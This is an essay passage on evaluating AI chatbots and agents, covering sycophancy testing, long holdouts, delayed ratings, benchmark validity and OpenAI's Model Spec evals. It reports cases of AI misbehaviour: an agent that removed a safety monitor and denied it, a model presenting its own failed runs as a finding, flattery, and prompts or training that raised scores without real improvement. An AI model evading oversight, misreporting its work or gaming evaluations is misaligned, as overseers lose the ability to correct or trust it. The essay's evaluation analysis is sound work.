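These tests have a big advantage over guardrails on a website. Suppose the current model flatters users in 5% of test conversations and the developer wants to rule out a rise of more than one percentage point. By the usual formula, a non-inferiority test needs about

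16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 7,600 conversations

with each model. A website has to find that many users, whereas an AI developer can generate the conversations automatically and expose nobody to the new model. The harder task is making them realistic. Thousands of variations on a few situations won't reveal a fault that appears only in a situation nobody thought of, or after weeks of conversation with the same person.

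Saved models also help developers catch small permitted losses that add up. If ten successive releases each flatter people 0.8 points more often than the one before, each stays within a one-point margin, but the rate climbs from 5% to 13%. A developer who compares each release with the original model will catch the problem at the second release. Drug researchers similarly recommend going back to the original placebo trials, but they can't rerun them, whereas an AI developer can run the old model on new questions at any time.

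The advantage disappears if the tests become part of training. A team under pressure to pass a flattery test may add similar conversations to the training data, and the model may then improve much more on the test than in use. The same happens with less effort when developers tune prompts, which they increasingly do by automated search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which a new prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

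### Keeping some users on an older model

An AI company could run a holdout by keeping, say, 1% of a chatbot's users on last year's model and seeing how they fare. AI companies have published results from short A/B tests, such as Meta's test of models trained on heart reactions, but apparently none from a holdout lasting many months.

One reason may be that models change too fast. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. If people's habits respond to a new model as quickly as they do to a change in a social media ranking, half the effect would appear in a month and about 80% in ten weeks. But ten weeks would be far too short to measure an effect like that of Pandora's extra ads, which took more than a year to settle. A company could keep the holdout in place through several updates, but it would then measure their combined effect and couldn't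 tell which update was responsible.

Memory also makes Google's post-period harder to copy. If a chatbot company moved both groups to the same model at the end of an experiment, each person would still have memories saved during conversations with the earlier model. Any remaining difference between the groups could come from people's habits or from what the chatbot has stored about them. The second is a real possibility, because OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. The company could erase both groups' memories, but people would notice.

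How people use chatbots also changes. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Results from a holdout that began when most users wanted help with essays might be a poor predictor of how the same product change affects someone asking about a divorce.

Finally, an old model usually differs in manner and is also less capable, so people in the holdout group may leave because it is bad at programming. It would be better to train two versions of every release that differ only in the feature under study, such as whether the reward includes users' ratings, and keep each person in the same group through successive releases. Both groups would get the new capabilities, and the company could measure the slow effect of rewarding approval. The company would have to run the last stage of training twice and operate two models, which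 is expensive, but probably much less so than training a model from the beginning.

### Asking people after they know what happened

People usually give a thumbs-up within seconds of an answer, before they have acted on it. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried delaying the rating in several settings, including one where a chatbot advised people on what to buy. If the chatbot overstates what a product can do, the customer will be pleased at first and disappointed later. The researchers therefore simulated what would happen after someone followed the advice, and only then collected the rating. People who used models trained on these later ratings achieved their goals more often, and were more satisfied, than people who used models trained on immediate ratings.

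The method works only as well as the simulation. It is fairly easy to simulate a customer discovering that a television lacks a feature, but much harder to simulate the next five years of a marriage. A company could instead ask a sample of real users a week or a month later how things had turned out. Few would reply, and those who did may not be typical, but even a small sample could show whether the answers users rate highly at first are also the ones they rate highly later.

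Later judgements can also be wrong. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

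The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerned the tools of early 2025. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI was by then speeding programmers up, but METR didn't trust the estimate because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They declined to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. A company that tried to run a long holdout without its chatbot would have the same trouble.

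The programmers' misjudgment is more lasting evidence. They were experts judging work they had just completed, and they were wrong about the direction of the effect. Surveys are more reliable when they ask about something people can observe, such as whether a repair worked, than when they ask how long a task would have taken otherwise.

### Checking scores against real work

Developers and customers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as a proxy for how useful a model will be. The research organisation Epoch AI checked that proxy by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by hand as if an employee had submitted them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models each met 65% of the criteria.

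A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a wider gap between newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

Another test of expert work ranks models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but called it bad at software engineering. Both results could be right, since a model can be good at contracts and poor at planning research. To validate a benchmark, a developer therefore needs tasks from its own users' work, just as a company needs long experiments on its own product to validate a surrogate.

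The scoring method matters too, because meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean that 65% of the work is usable. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on answer length set so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about the models under study. Hong and colleagues write that a person would have had to reject or revise every output. The Remote Labor Index avoids partial credit by counting the share of freelance projects on which an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Partial credit is reasonable if a person will correct the output anyway, but misleading if nobody will check it.

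### Writing the goal down

A developer can describe the behaviour it wants in words, instead of relying on a metric, and train the model to follow that description, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" isn't enough. A more intelligent model can often solve a mathematical problem, but intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. A detailed document also gives outsiders something specific to disagree with. The Model Spec includes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but it leaves open which time is beneficial, a question YouTube also had to answer about watch time.

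OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Some of the new text addresses the difference between what people approve of now and what they would want on reflection. OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should then leave the decision to them.

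In Kleinberg's terms, the chatbot should ask users what their reflective selves want, without claiming to answer for them, whereas a video feed has no way to ask. The Spec also covers flattery. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the chatbot to take a particular side, but the chatbot shouldn't assume they want this just because they might like to hear it.

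Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

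To measure how far a model complies, someone has to turn the written requirements back into numbers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for an earlier version of the Spec. Researchers picked out 225 specific requirements and, with help from AI models, wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, read the Spec and graded each response from 1 to 7. OpenAI took the median of five grades and counted 6 or 7 as compliant.

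| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, though some of it may reflect changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models. The difference between 87% and 89% is about what chance would produce with 596 conversations. The test has fewer than three conversations per requirement, too few to show reliably whether a model follows any particular one. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight requirements by importance or by how often they matter in real use. The conversations are also simple, and none is designed to trick the model.

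The model that did the grading also received the highest score. Epoch found that models tend to rate their own output above better human work, so the grader may have scored itself too highly. OpenAI checked the notes against human judgements of sample responses, which should limit the bias. Grading every model with a panel of systems from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, would be a better safeguard.

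Outsiders have run similar audits. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies, also with AI judges. The most compliant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 84% against Anthropic's written principles, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79%. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence about how models behave, which these audits provide, and evidence about the process a developer follows. An outsider who knew which reward signals a company used and which tests could block a launch would rely less on a few hundred sample conversations.

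A written specification therefore serves as the first step in Google's procedure for choosing metrics, but developers still have to carry out the later steps. The Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI still released the GPT-4o update because it had no launch test for sycophancy.

### Does the comparison with products mislead?

A critic could argue that metrics were a workaround for software that couldn't understand its purpose. YouTube's ranking system had no concept of wasted time, so engineers had to give it a number to optimise. A language model can read a description of the goal, ask the user what they want and apply a principle to a case its designers never considered. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can also check the answer directly. On this view, developers who adopt product teams' practices will bring back crude proxies they no longer need.

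A critic could object that product experiments are designed to measure averages, and an AI agent's harmful mistakes can be too rare to affect an average. They can also be harder to undo. If an update makes a website slightly worse, the company can reverse it the next day. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records or encourages a delusion, rolling back the update may not repair the harm.

The point about understanding is partly right. A model can discuss the angry email with its user, which no ranking formula could do. But a rubric also describes the goal in words, and in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues the graders were language models that could read it. Training still produced answers that satisfied the grader but didn't fit the description. A developer also needs some way to measure whether a model has understood the goal or has only learned to produce answers that look as if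 it had. The critic's case is much stronger where a computer can check the answer, as long as passing the check is all the user wants.

The critic is right that ordinary A/B tests can miss rare harms. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, a set of 596 random test conversations has a 94% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a single case. A test of that size is feasible with simulated conversations, but seldom with a survey of users. For still rarer harms, developers have to search deliberately for the situations that cause them and limit what an agent can do without permission. Product teams have less experience with this, because a bad ranking of videos could seldom do irreversible damage in a single visit.
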